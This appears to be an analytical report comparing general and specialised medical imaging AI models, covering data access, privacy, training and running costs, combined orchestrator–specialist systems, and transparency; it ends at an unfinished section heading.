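On 18 September 2026, *Science* published a study of DAMO RADAR, an abdominal CT system from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University's medical school. Its developers call it a generalist, but in this report's terms it is a medical model that covers many conditions. It learned from the hospital's existing CT reports, so doctors did not have to label large numbers of scans, according to an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026).

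When the developers matched whole scans to whole reports, small abnormalities were lost among the many organs. They then observed that radiologists read an abdominal scan one organ at a time. RADAR likewise divides the scan by organ and matches each organ to the part of the report that describes it. To check for a disease, it compares the image with a statement that the disease is present and another that it is absent.

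In the hospital where it was developed, RADAR had an average AUROC of 91.3% across 146 conditions. At eight other centres, the average was about 89.5%, although each centre covered only 68 to 136 of the conditions. In a reading test, RADAR was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. With its help, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of abnormalities they found) rose by 10%, and they read scans 30.7% faster.

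RADAR is good evidence that a model can learn a wide range of diagnoses from routine reports. The comparison 新智元 describes is with radiologists, so it does not show whether a frontier model could do the same.

### Can general developers get the same data?

Seah's prediction that the gap will last assumes that general developers won't have access to hospital data. Google, which makes Gemini, is already a counterexample. It trained MedGemma on private CT and MRI slices from a network of US outpatient imaging centres, as well as skin images from three countries. Sellergren and colleagues say that licensing restrictions prevent them from sharing the private datasets. Google could technically use such data in a general model if its licences allowed it.

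Other archives are harder to obtain. The University of Michigan shares data only for non-commercial research and assesses each request, so a company would have to negotiate different terms or find another hospital. Lack of access to hospital archives is therefore a better explanation of why today's general models are weak at brain scans than a reason to expect them to stay weak. If hospital data is what they lack, a general model trained on enough of it should improve too.

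Access to reports does not guarantee good results either. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six VLMs on 247 X-rays. The best, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad, found 27% of the nodules, and another found only one nodule in 154 cases. The test was small and used the models off the shelf. Still, Seah uses lung nodules to explain why radiology needs specialised training, and LLaVA-Rad missed most of them despite having that training.

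### Do models trained in one place work elsewhere?

A model trained at one hospital may learn patterns specific to its scanners and radiologists. The results so far are fairly reassuring. Neuro-VL's tests included 24 public datasets, with patients from 21 countries, and RADAR lost less than two points on average at other centres. *Neuro-JEPA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested another brain MRI model, trained on 1.55 million scans, on 47 tasks from three health systems and 12 public datasets. It reports that the model had the best overall performance and worked well across patient groups. Many patients in the Michigan archive also brought scans from imaging centres in other states, which makes its data more varied.

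But public datasets can be easier than ordinary hospital work. From datasets with outlined abnormalities, Zhao and colleagues used only studies in which the abnormality was larger than the dataset's median, to make sure it was visible. This helped every model in the comparison, so it does not explain Neuro-VL's lead, but it leaves out many of the small abnormalities that radiologists are most likely to miss. The researchers also say that tests on old scans can't show how the model would cope with new scanning methods or a changing group of patients. They plan a study in which the model reads new cases as they arrive.

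### Privacy and consent

Pooling several archives would reduce dependence on one hospital, but each hospital has legal duties to its patients. The university's ethics board approved both Michigan studies, which reused scans that doctors had ordered for treatment. US rules allow such a board to waive individual consent when the risk to patients is minimal and asking everyone would be impractical. The Michigan scans go back to 1995, so the researchers could hardly have contacted all 440,000 people.

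US privacy law also lets hospitals share health records without patients' permission once they remove identifying details. For a chest X-ray, this may mean deleting the name, dates and other text. A head scan is harder to anonymize because software can reconstruct the face from it. Removing the face or skull from the image protects the patient, but the model then trains on images that differ from those it will receive in a hospital.

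Even testing a frontier model on patient scans requires safeguards. Kondepudi and colleagues signed agreements binding OpenAI and Anthropic to US health privacy rules before sending scans to GPT-5 and Claude. Combining archives for training would require agreements among all the hospitals involved. Patients who accept academic research may also object to a company using their scans to build a product.

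Hospitals can share a trained model instead of moving scans. The Michigan team released the weights of NeuroVFM and Neuro-VL for non-commercial use. Sharing weights exposes much less than sharing scans, but neural networks can memorise some of their training examples. Kondepudi and colleagues are therefore too confident when they describe releasing the weights as a way to spread what the model has learned without any risk of leaking patient information. Before releasing a model, a hospital should check whether anyone can extract patient data from it.

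## What does it cost to train, adapt and run each kind of model?

A hospital that adapts an existing model will usually spend much more on staff than on computing. Medical models are not inherently cheaper to fine-tune or run than general models of the same size, so medical pretraining saves a hospital money mainly by reducing the number of scans doctors have to label. The developer normally pays for pretraining, and the hospital pays for labelling, fine-tuning, running the model, and validating it again after each change.

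### Pretraining

Researchers measure training in GPU-hours. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation. Eight of them running for 40 hours use 320 GPU-hours. The unit is rough because a data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 does far more computation in an hour than a gaming card such as the RTX 3090.

Training LLaVA-Med in 2023 took one day on a server with eight GPUs, or at most 192 GPU-hours. Newer medical VLMs take longer to train, largely because they learn from more data. *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) trained the general model Qwen2-VL further on 3.57 million examples. *Hulu-Med* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) joined a SigLIP vision encoder to Qwen language models and used 16.7 million examples.

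Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMidnight*, describe an open copy of Midnight, an encoder for tissue slides. They put its training cost at $800, or $2.50 per GPU-hour. The table applies that rate to the other models:

| Model | Starting point | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | DINOv2 | 320 | $800 |
| Aloe-Vision 7B | Qwen2-VL | 500 | $1,250 |
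| Hulu-Med 7B | SigLIP and Qwen2.5 | 4,100 | $10,250 |
| Aloe-Vision 72B | Qwen2-VL | 4,500 | $11,250 |
| Midnight | DINOv2 | 10,752 | $26,880 |
| Hulu-Med 32B | SigLIP and Qwen2.5 | 38,000 | $95,000 |

These prices exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which may make up most of the high development cost that Zhong and colleagues mention.

At seven billion parameters, Hulu-Med took eight times as long to train as Aloe-Vision. It was trained on nearly five times as many examples, including three-dimensional scans and videos. Its developers limited the computation by discarding about 55% of the tokens (the pieces of image or text that a language model processes) from scans and videos, with little loss of accuracy in their tests.

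Every model in the table started from a general one. Google did the same with MedGemma, partly to reduce computing. Grandhi and colleagues measured the benefit by training two encoders with the same settings, one from DINOv2's weights and the other from random weights. Before any pathology training, the DINOv2 encoder scored 0.74 on a set of pathology tasks and the random one scored 0.37. After 137,500 training steps, they scored 0.80 and 0.78, so most of the advantage had disappeared. Training a generative model from scratch would be much more expensive, because the developer would also have to train a language model.

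Midnight and OpenMidnight both started from DINOv2 and were trained on about 12,000 public slides. Midnight trained for a million steps on 32 GPUs. OpenMidnight 1.1 used one thirty-fourth as many GPU-hours and ranked just ahead of Midnight in a comparison of 14 encoders. The compute a developer reports can therefore be far more than a model needs to reach similar performance.

Pretraining three-dimensional models can also take fairly little compute. *HSENet* (2025), a model for chest CT, was trained on eight RTX 3090 cards in two stages of 26–28 hours each, or about 430 GPU-hours in total. For another CT model, *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) reports 140 GPU-hours on a full set of 15,000 scans and 37 on a selected 4,500. The saving from using fewer scans is useful only if the model performs as well as it does when trained on the full set.

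### Labelling

Expert time is expensive even where salaries are relatively low. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of specialists to review 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. The study's estimated cost was about $40 per case, or $2 at Nigerian public-sector salaries. The specialists read each patient's record separately, met to agree on a diagnosis, and then judged the diagnoses made by the ward doctors and an AI model, which is much more work than labelling a scan.

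For simpler labels, a hospital can estimate the cost from the number of scans *n*, the minutes per scan *m* and the doctor's hourly cost *w*:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{n\,m\,w}{60}$$

At five minutes per scan and $150 an hour, 2,000 scans cost $25,000. Having a second doctor read every scan doubles that.

Medical pretraining can reduce a hospital's labelling costs. NeuroVFM, the Michigan brain-scan encoder, needed 32–56% fewer positive CT examples than competing models. If a hospital could reduce its whole labelled set by the same proportion, it would save $8,000–14,000 of the $25,000 labelling cost. Taking labels from existing radiology reports would save more, but the hospital would still need doctors to check the test set.

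### Fine-tuning and memory

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many as *W*.

The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, so LoRA can change every weight in the matrix. But it can't change them independently, because every column of *BA* is a weighted sum of the same 16 columns of *B*. Raising the rank to 32 allows more complicated changes but doubles the number of trained parameters. *B* normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as released before training. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W* permanently, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

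The main saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter. The weight and its gradient, which indicates how to change the weight, take two bytes each. A more precise copy of the weight takes four, and two running averages that control the size of each change take eight in total. For a model with seven billion parameters, this adds up to 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on a standard H100 GPU.

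With LoRA, only the added matrices need all 16 bytes. In a common seven-billion-parameter design with 32 layers, rank-16 LoRA on all the large matrices trains about 40 million parameters, which take 0.6 GB:

| Method | Original weights | Everything else needed for training | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14 GB | 98 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 14 GB | 0.6 GB | 14.6 GB |
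| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 3.5 GB | 0.6 GB | 4.1 GB |

Storing a model's weights at four bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and adds a small amount of data to set the scale. Rounding can reduce accuracy, so the hospital should test the rounded model it plans to use, not the original.

Activations, the intermediate results that a GPU keeps while it calculates the gradients, need more memory when each example contains more images, as with scans that have many slices. Training HSENet used 22 GB of the 24 GB on each GPU, even with the language model's weights stored at eight bits. Fine-tuning HSENet to write reports took eight GPUs about 14 hours.

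A linear probe needs far less computing power. If each image's embedding has 1,000 numbers, a classifier for one finding has 1,001 parameters, and the embeddings of 2,000 images take about 8 MB. A laptop can train the classifier in seconds. Google also reduced the computation needed to encode images by releasing MedSigLIP at a resolution of 448 × 448 pixels, half the width and height that MedGemma uses. This cuts the number of patches per image to a quarter, and the *MedGemma Technical Report* found that the model still performed reasonably well on many medical tasks.

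### Running the model

Sellergren and colleagues report a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model they compared it with. They don't name that model or explain the calculation. The same figure appeared in the July 2025 technical report, so it probably reflects older models and prices. How much a hospital saves also depends on the price per case. A 500-fold reduction is worth having if the more expensive model costs 50 cents per case, but hardly matters if it costs two cents.

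Bassett and colleagues measured the price per case. They gave ten frontier models the notes, test results, scans and radiology reports of real inpatients. Three AI judges then scored the models' answers against the specialists' diagnoses. The table gives approximate costs at late-2025 prices for four of the models, and an average score for diagnosis and safety:

| Model | Cost per case | Score (1 to 5) | Cases answered (of 300) |
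|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.01 | 2.93 | 288 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $0.02 | 3.19 | 287 |
| GPT-5.1 | $0.15 | 3.35 | 288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.50 | 3.22 | 298 |

GPT-5 Mini came within 5% of the best score for about an eighth of the price. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest price per token, but Gemini 3 Pro cost the most per case because its default image settings used about five times as many tokens as other models. The two Claude models answered only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time. A hospital should therefore compare prices on its own scans and count the cases that each model fails to answer.

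The models received the radiologist's report as well as the scan, so two cents is not the price of reading a scan without a radiologist. Making the report readable raised their scores by about 6% on average. The study still shows that a frontier model's fee is likely to be a small part of the budget for many hospitals.

Running a small model locally costs about the same each year however many scans it processes. Suppose a workstation with one GPU costs $4,000, lasts four years, and uses 400 watts around the clock at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It costs about $1,530 a year, or 15 cents per scan at 10,000 scans a year, which is more than GPT-5 Mini but less than Gemini 3 Pro. The workstation becomes cheaper than a service charging two cents per scan above about 76,500 scans a year, and cheaper than one charging 50 cents above about 3,060.

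The workstation is expensive per scan because it would be idle most of the time. HSENet takes 3.6 seconds to write a report, so 10,000 reports would take about 10 hours. A hospital could reduce the cost per scan by using the same GPU for several tasks.

A small medical model isn't always fast. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) reports how long several models took to answer questions about ECGs from two datasets. On one RTX A6000 GPU, MedGemma 4B took 13 hours on one dataset and 15 on the other, while MedGemma 1.5 4B took 110 and 122. The two models are the same size, so the newer one is probably slower because it writes longer answers. Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model with twice as many parameters, matched the older MedGemma's times.

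Medical training can also shorten a model's answers, which makes it cheaper to run. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks for language models, priced local models at $2 per H100-hour. Baichuan M3, a medical model, was noticeably cheaper to run than the general model it was built on, because the general model wrote out much more reasoning. Models with open weights were not always cheaper, though. GLM-4.7, the best of them, cost more per question than the cheapest frontier models and scored lower than several of them.

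### Validating again after a change

A hospital needs to retest a model whenever it changes the weights, the instructions or the version, regardless of any legal rules on changes. The computing for these tests is fairly cheap. *MedHELM* (2025) estimates that running nine language models on 35 medical benchmarks would cost at most $11,739 at May 2025 prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for $1,571 of this, about half of which paid for AI judges to mark the answers.

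A hospital with a single task needs a much smaller test. Running a model on 400 scans at 2–50 cents each costs $8–200. Software can compare yes/no answers with saved labels, but someone has to judge written reports. At the Johannesburg specialists' $40 per case, reviewing 300 reports would cost $12,000.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a decline. If a model finds a share *p* of the abnormalities in *n* abnormal scans, the 95% margin of error is roughly

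$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 abnormal scans and a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many abnormal scans. Testing the old and new versions of a model on the same scans helps, because doctors can concentrate on the cases where the answers differ.

### Do falling prices remove the case for small medical models?

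Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-cent case would cost about four cents after a year, and a two-cent case about 0.15 cents.

Short text questions now cost very little to run. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests calculations in medical physics, reports a cost per question of 0.46 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.05 cents for GPT-6 Luna and about 0.025 cents for Gemma 3 27B, a much older open-weight model. Using Gemma instead of Luna would save $2.50 over 10,000 questions, which is too little to justify buying a GPU.

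But a hospital gets the lower price only by switching to a newer or smaller model, which it then has to validate. At 10,000 cases a year, cutting the price per case from 2 cents to 0.15 cents saves $185 a year, much less than the cost of a few days of staff time. Cutting it from 50 cents to 4 cents saves about $4,600, which could be worth the work. Epoch AI's estimate is also about benchmark scores, and a cheaper model that matches an older one on a science test may be worse at reading a particular type of scan.

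Running cost is therefore much less of a reason to choose a small medical model now that prices have fallen, except at high volumes or where the only adequate frontier model is expensive. Small models still have other advantages, such as offline use and control over updates. *MedPhysBench* notes that cost and local use matter most to departments with few physicists, and many of these departments are in poorer countries. Cheaper computing also makes medical models cheaper to build, as OpenMidnight's $800 bill illustrates.

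### A budget for 2,000 labelled scans and one GPU

In this example, a hospital wants to detect one abnormality on CT. It already has 2,000 labelled scans, 500 of them abnormal, and the workstation described above, with 24 GB of GPU memory. It divides the scans by patient into 1,400 for training, 200 for choosing settings and 400 for testing, of which 100 are abnormal. It expects to process 10,000 scans a year.

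The hospital first tries linear probes, which should take less than a day of computing. It then fine-tunes MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B with LoRA. Each model has up to five billion parameters, so its 16-bit weights take at most 10 GB and leave room for activations. A rough estimate of the training time is

$$\text{hours}=\frac{6NT}{3600R}$$

*N* is the number of parameters in the language model, here about four billion. *T* is the number of tokens processed in training, and *R* is the number of operations the GPU performs per second. With 20 slices per scan and 256 tokens per slice, plus 250 for the text, each scan has about 5,400 tokens. Four passes through 1,400 scans make about 30 million tokens. If the GPU sustains 20 trillion operations per second, one run takes about 10 hours. Trying five learning rates for each of the two models takes 100 hours, or just over four days, plus a few hours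 to run the vision encoders once and store their output.

The alternative is to use a frontier model over the internet without fine-tuning. The table compares the first-year costs, assuming $75 an hour for an engineer, $150 for a radiologist and five minutes to read each scan:

| Cost | Assumption | Local model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer has already paid | $0 | $0 |
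| Existing labels | Already paid for; $25,000 to replace | $0 | $0 |
| Second reading of test scans | 400 scans | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Engineer's set-up time | 160 hours local, 80 hours frontier | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Workstation and electricity | As above | $1,530 | $0 |
| Fees | 10,000 scans at 2–50 cents | $0 | $200–5,000 |
| Two further validations | Each 16 engineer hours and 100 scans reread | $4,900 | $4,900 |
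| Total | | $23,430 | $16,100–20,900 |

The budget leaves out regulatory review, security, and connecting the software to the hospital's systems, any of which could cost more than everything in the table. It also assumes that both models are accurate enough to use, since the frontier model's lower price doesn't matter if it misses too many abnormalities.

For the local model, the workstation and electricity make up about 7% of the total. The costs in the table are almost the same for MedGemma and Gemma 3, so the hospital can pick whichever does better on the 200 scans set aside for choosing settings. The choice would affect the budget if the hospital had no labels yet. If MedGemma reached the required accuracy with 1,000 labelled scans and Gemma 3 needed 2,000, the hospital would save $12,500 by choosing MedGemma.

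From the second year, once set-up is done, the local model costs about $6,430 a year and the frontier model $5,100–9,900. At 100,000 scans a year, the local model still costs the same if one GPU can handle the work, while the frontier model costs $6,900–54,900.

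## Do general and medical models work better together?

A general model that can use medical models usually does better than the general model alone, sometimes by a wide margin. The combination's advantage over a good medical model is smaller and less certain. A wrong finding from a medical model can also turn the general model's correct answer into a wrong one.

### How a general model calls a medical one

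*Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) describes two main designs for medical agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps. In one, several models debate or vote. Zhong and colleagues tested this design with copies of a single model, so their results do not show what a medical model adds. In the other, a general model, called the orchestrator, uses medical models as tools.

Maksudov, Curran and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, built a benchmark in which agents operate a radiology viewer. In one task, the instruction is to use an external detection model to find and outline a lung nodule on a chest CT. The general model needs five calls:

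1. It requests a list of the scans in the patient's study and picks out the CT.
2. It sends the CT's identifier to the detector, which returns a label for each nodule, the slices it covers, a confidence score and a recommended slice.
3. It queries the detector about that slice and receives the nodule's outline as a list of pixel coordinates.
4. It moves the viewer to the slice.
5. It passes the coordinates to a drawing tool, which places the outline on the scan.

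In this task, the general model receives only the detector's output, not the CT, and passes it on. In a similar task with breast MRI, it copies the detector's findings into a structured report.

### ABRA: perfect findings or real images

ABRA, which appeared in May 2026, uses a simulated detector instead of a real medical model. The detector returns the reference answer, which for lung nodules is a consensus of up to four radiologists. Agents with the detector can't view the images. In the other condition, which the researchers call "real", agents can view the images but have no detector.

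The table shows results for five of the ten models. The nodule score measures how well the agent's outline overlaps with the reference outline, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Nodule, perfect findings | Nodule, images only | Breast report, perfect findings | Breast report, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
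| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The models had little trouble with the software. On the image-only nodule tasks, all ten scored at least 0.89 for carrying out their tool calls. Claude always drew on a correct slice, which the instruction usually named. But when outlining a nodule on a single slice, it typically centred its outline 116 pixels from the nodule, and a typical nodule was about 12 pixels wide. The breast scores are higher partly because models can guess common values and near misses earn half marks.

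Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in perception, and suggest that a specialised model should supply the findings while a general model manages the workflow. ABRA supports their conclusion better than their suggestion. Claude's score of 1.00 shows that it can copy a correct answer into the right place, but not that it would do well with a detector that makes mistakes. No medical model was tested on the image-only tasks, so the benchmark can't show that one would interpret the images better than a general model. The nodule tasks also use only 22 nodules from nine patients.

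Agents can still make many errors when their tools are perfect. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026) gave agents perfect tools for answering questions about three-dimensional CT scans. Errors fell from 70% to 36% on measurement questions and from 72% to 49% on medical reasoning. On 17–18% of all questions, the agents repeated actions until they ran out of steps. Fine-tuning them to use the tools almost eliminated these loops and raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, but they still drew wrong conclusions from correct tool outputs. ABRA's tasks with perfect findings require little reasoning from tool outputs, which probably explains why agents scored so high on them.

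### GSCo: a large model advised by small ones

Generalist–Specialist Collaboration (GSCo) uses real models and has the largest one make the final diagnosis. He, Nie and colleagues first described it in the April 2024 preprint *GSCo*. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the extended study, *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist-Specialist Collaboration*, on 1 May 2026.

The large model, MedDr, has 40 billion parameters. It is itself a medical model, because its developers fine-tuned the general model InternVL on about two million medical samples. The specialists are small image classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned ten for each of 20 diagnosis datasets, using a single consumer GPU for each classifier. GSCo therefore tests whether a broad medical model benefits from narrow ones, which is not quite the same as pairing a general model with a medical one.

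When a new image arrives, the ten classifiers for that dataset each give a diagnosis. The system also uses a classifier's embedding of the image to find the five most similar training images. MedDr then receives the image, the ten diagnoses and the labels of those five images, and makes its own diagnosis.

He and colleagues call a dataset "in-domain" if MedDr had trained on its training images and "out-of-domain" if it had not. The classifiers had trained on every dataset, so the out-of-domain images were a new type of test only for MedDr. The table gives the preprint's results for seven datasets, as accuracy or F1:

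| Dataset | New to MedDr? | MedDr | Best single classifier | Vote of ten classifiers | GSCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue (accuracy) | No | 90.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 93.2 |
| Skin lesions (F1) | No | 33.2 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| Spine X-rays (F1) | No | 26.8 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| Pneumonia X-rays (accuracy) | Yes | 87.3 | 90.4 | 87.0 | 96.0 |
| Breast ultrasound (accuracy) | Yes | 71.8 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 93.0 |
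| Bowel tissue (F1) | Yes | 23.1 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| Breast masses, mammogram (accuracy) | Yes | 51.3 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 68.8 |

GSCo had the best overall ranking on both groups of datasets. According to the preprint's abstract, it also beat the specialists on every out-of-domain dataset, but the mammogram result contradicts this. At least one of the ten classifiers beat GSCo on four of the 20 datasets. That comparison is a little unfair to GSCo, because a hospital wouldn't know in advance which classifier would do best.

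The classifiers contributed much more than MedDr did. He and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately on nine datasets, where MedDr alone averaged 54.4 and a simple vote of the ten classifiers averaged 72.7. Giving the classifiers' diagnoses to MedDr raised its average to 74.7, only two points above the vote, and most of that two-point gain came from one set of retinal scans. Adding the similar cases raised the average to 76.8.

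The published study includes a harder test, using images from a collection that the classifiers had not trained on. SmartX Lab, which developed GSCo, reports the results in a 2026 summary with the same title as the paper. On skin lesions, GSCo had an F1 score of 84.2, compared with 82.9 for the best classifier and 75.5 for MedDr. In another test, six of seven radiologists preferred GSCo's chest X-ray reports to those of a specialised report-writing model.

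The small gain may still be worthwhile because the classifiers are cheap. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's announcement of the study (2026), adapting GSCo to a new task can cost as little as a hundredth as much as fine-tuning the large model. But a hospital that only needs a diagnosis could run the classifiers alone for even less.

### A general model with real medical tools

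Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the third position in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*. They gave the general model Qwen3-VL 8B the outputs of real imaging tools, most of them medical. For pneumonia in children, the tools described chest X-rays or found similar cases. For glaucoma, three tools outlined the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. A cup that takes up a large share of the disc is a sign of glaucoma.

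The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

| System | Glaucoma | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B alone | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with all tool outputs | 62.7 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B with checked tool outputs | 73.0 | 83.7 |
| Hulu-Med 14B alone (medical) | 61.1 | 82.2 |
| MedGemma 4B alone (medical) | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The tools raised the general model's pneumonia score by 14.5 points, but only to the level of Hulu-Med, a single medical model. Hulu-Med may have had an advantage, since its training data could include X-rays from the same source. On glaucoma, the tools helped only after a separate step removed unreliable outputs.

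*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) tested a combined system on 613 heart cases from 514 patients. GPT-4o received findings from one specialist model that read ECGs and another that interpreted echocardiography reports. The combination did significantly better than either kind of model alone on three clinical decision tasks. The system can also call in a clinician when the models disagree or are uncertain.

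A combined system can also do worse than the general model alone if the medical model passes on too little information. In the Michigan tests, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on CT diagnosis questions when given NeuroVFM's written findings than when given the scans.

### Wrong findings can spread

In the glaucoma test, giving Qwen3-VL all three outlines turned 178 correct answers out of 400 into wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the outlines also helped it detect glaucoma cases it had missed. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was 83% on images with no seriously wrong outlines, 61% on those with one, and below 50% on those with two or three.

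They measure the effect of a tool's output with this formula:

$$v=\ln q(y\mid x,A)-\ln q(y\mid x)$$

Here *q* is the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis *y*, *x* is the image and *A* is the tool's output. If a wrong outline lowers that probability from 80% to 30%, *v* is ln(0.3/0.8), or about −0.98. An ideal reader could ignore a bad outline, so *v* would never need to be negative, but a language model can't reliably ignore something in its prompt.

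Their remedy is to use a second copy of Qwen3-VL as a checker, which receives the image and the tool outputs but not the first copy's reasoning, and selects which outputs to pass on. It passed on 76–87% of the correct outlines and 19–22% of the wrong ones. The same general model could therefore identify many bad outlines when checking them was its only task, even though they misled it when it had to make a diagnosis. The method depends on having something to check, such as an outline, so it may work less well when a tool only states that a scan shows cancer.

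Studies of other agents found the same problem. *Meissa* (2026) describes cases in which a medical tool marked a large area that did not contain the relevant structure, and the general model accepted the result. Outside medicine, *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which a model had the right answer before receiving a wrong tool output. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 cases (14%).

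More capable general models may be less vulnerable. In samples of 100 errors from each model, *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) found faulty reasoning after a tool call in 12% of GPT-5's errors and 74% of those of the much smaller InternVL3-8B. MedDr was also partly robust to wrong classifier predictions. When the GSCo researchers made every classifier label lymph node images as normal, MedDr still identified 67.6% of the tumours. But it missed the other third, although it was about 91% accurate on this dataset without the classifiers' predictions.

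### Correct findings can be lost

A general model can also spoil a correct finding. In ABRA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied every finding exactly, but Gemma 4 altered the outline in 10 of 23 single-slice tasks. Gemini 3 Pro consulted the breast MRI detector every time and then failed to submit a report in 42% of cases. In 62% of its reports, Kimi K2.5 changed the lesion's stated location within the breast. Its score was still 0.94 because location counted for only a tenth of the total.

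A simple calculation shows how much these losses matter. Suppose the medical model finds a share *d* of abnormalities, the general model keeps a share *k* of those findings, and it recovers a share *r* of the abnormalities that the medical model missed. The combined system finds

$$s=dk+(1-d)r$$

With *d* at 90%, *k* at 95% and *r* at zero, the system finds 85.5% of abnormalities, fewer than the medical model would find alone. To match the medical model, the general model would have to recover 45% of the abnormalities that the medical model missed. ABRA's image-only results suggest that this is unlikely for small lung nodules. The general model could still be useful for rejecting false alarms or writing the report. In either case, a hospital could keep the medical model's findings visible to the radiologist.

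### Validating a combined system

Developers have to test the two models together as well as separately, because separate tests don't show how the general model responds to the medical model's mistakes. An update to either model can change the result of the joint test. With two versions of each model in use, there are four possible pairs to test.

If only the general model changes, the developers can reuse the medical model's saved findings, including the wrong ones, and count how many the new general model keeps, changes or rejects. A July 2026 review described in Scientist Live's *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test* favours combining general models, specialised systems and human oversight. It also calls for records of inputs, outputs and software versions, and for revalidation after updates. In a combined system, those records need to include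 the medical model's original finding, because the final answer alone does not show which model made a mistake.

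## What is hidden in these models, and can outsiders check it?

Open weights let outsiders test a medical model, but they don't reveal what its developers trained it on. Frontier companies usually keep both the weights and the training data secret, and the public summaries of commercial devices often omit basic facts about how the manufacturer tested them. Most models can produce some kind of explanation for an answer, but in experiments these explanations often left out what the model had relied on and did little to help clinicians catch errors.

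### Five kinds of transparency

People use "transparency" for at least five different things, and a model can offer one without the others.

If developers disclose their training data, a reviewer can check whether it included the relevant diseases, scanners and kinds of patient, and whether it contained any test images. Without that information, nobody outside the company can rule out contamination or predict where the model is likely to be weak. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) recommends data cards and model cards, short standard documents on how developers built a dataset or model and when it is suitable for use.

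Access to the weights lets outsiders test a fixed version of a model. Independent researchers have done this with MedGemma, and Sellergren and colleagues report some of the results. On a difficult test of telling correct medical answers from plausible wrong ones, MedGemma 4B scored 0.50 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.09. On ReXrank, a public ranking of models that write chest X-ray reports, MedGemma 4B ranked first on two datasets by one measure but near the middle on two others. Outsiders can also test a closed model over the internet, but only in the versions its maker currently offers and only with scans they are allowed to send.

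A version history links each answer to the model that produced it. If accuracy falls, a hospital can then check whether the model or the patients changed. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (2026), which is about research trials, recommends recording the model version with each decision. It warns that an undocumented decision may be impossible to reconstruct by the time an inspector finds a problem.

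Results by patient group show whether a model works as well for women as for men, or for older patients as for younger ones, which an overall score can't show. An explanation of a single output, such as a highlighted area or a written argument, gives a clinician something to compare with the scan. Without one, the clinician has only the answer and perhaps a confidence score.

The table shows what outsiders can typically get for each kind of model:

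| | Closed frontier model | Open-weight medical model | Commercial clinical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very little | Medical datasets often named, some of them private | Often missing from public documents |
| Weights | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Version history | Depends on the company, which can withdraw old versions | Users can keep a fixed copy | FDA lists versions it authorised separately, but the base model may be unnamed |
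| Results by patient group | Rarely for a specific medical task | None in the main text of MedGemma's article | In few FDA summaries |
| Explanation of an answer | Written reasoning, sometimes shortened or hidden | Written reasoning, and outsiders can make heat maps | Varies, often marks on the image |

### Medical models have secrets too

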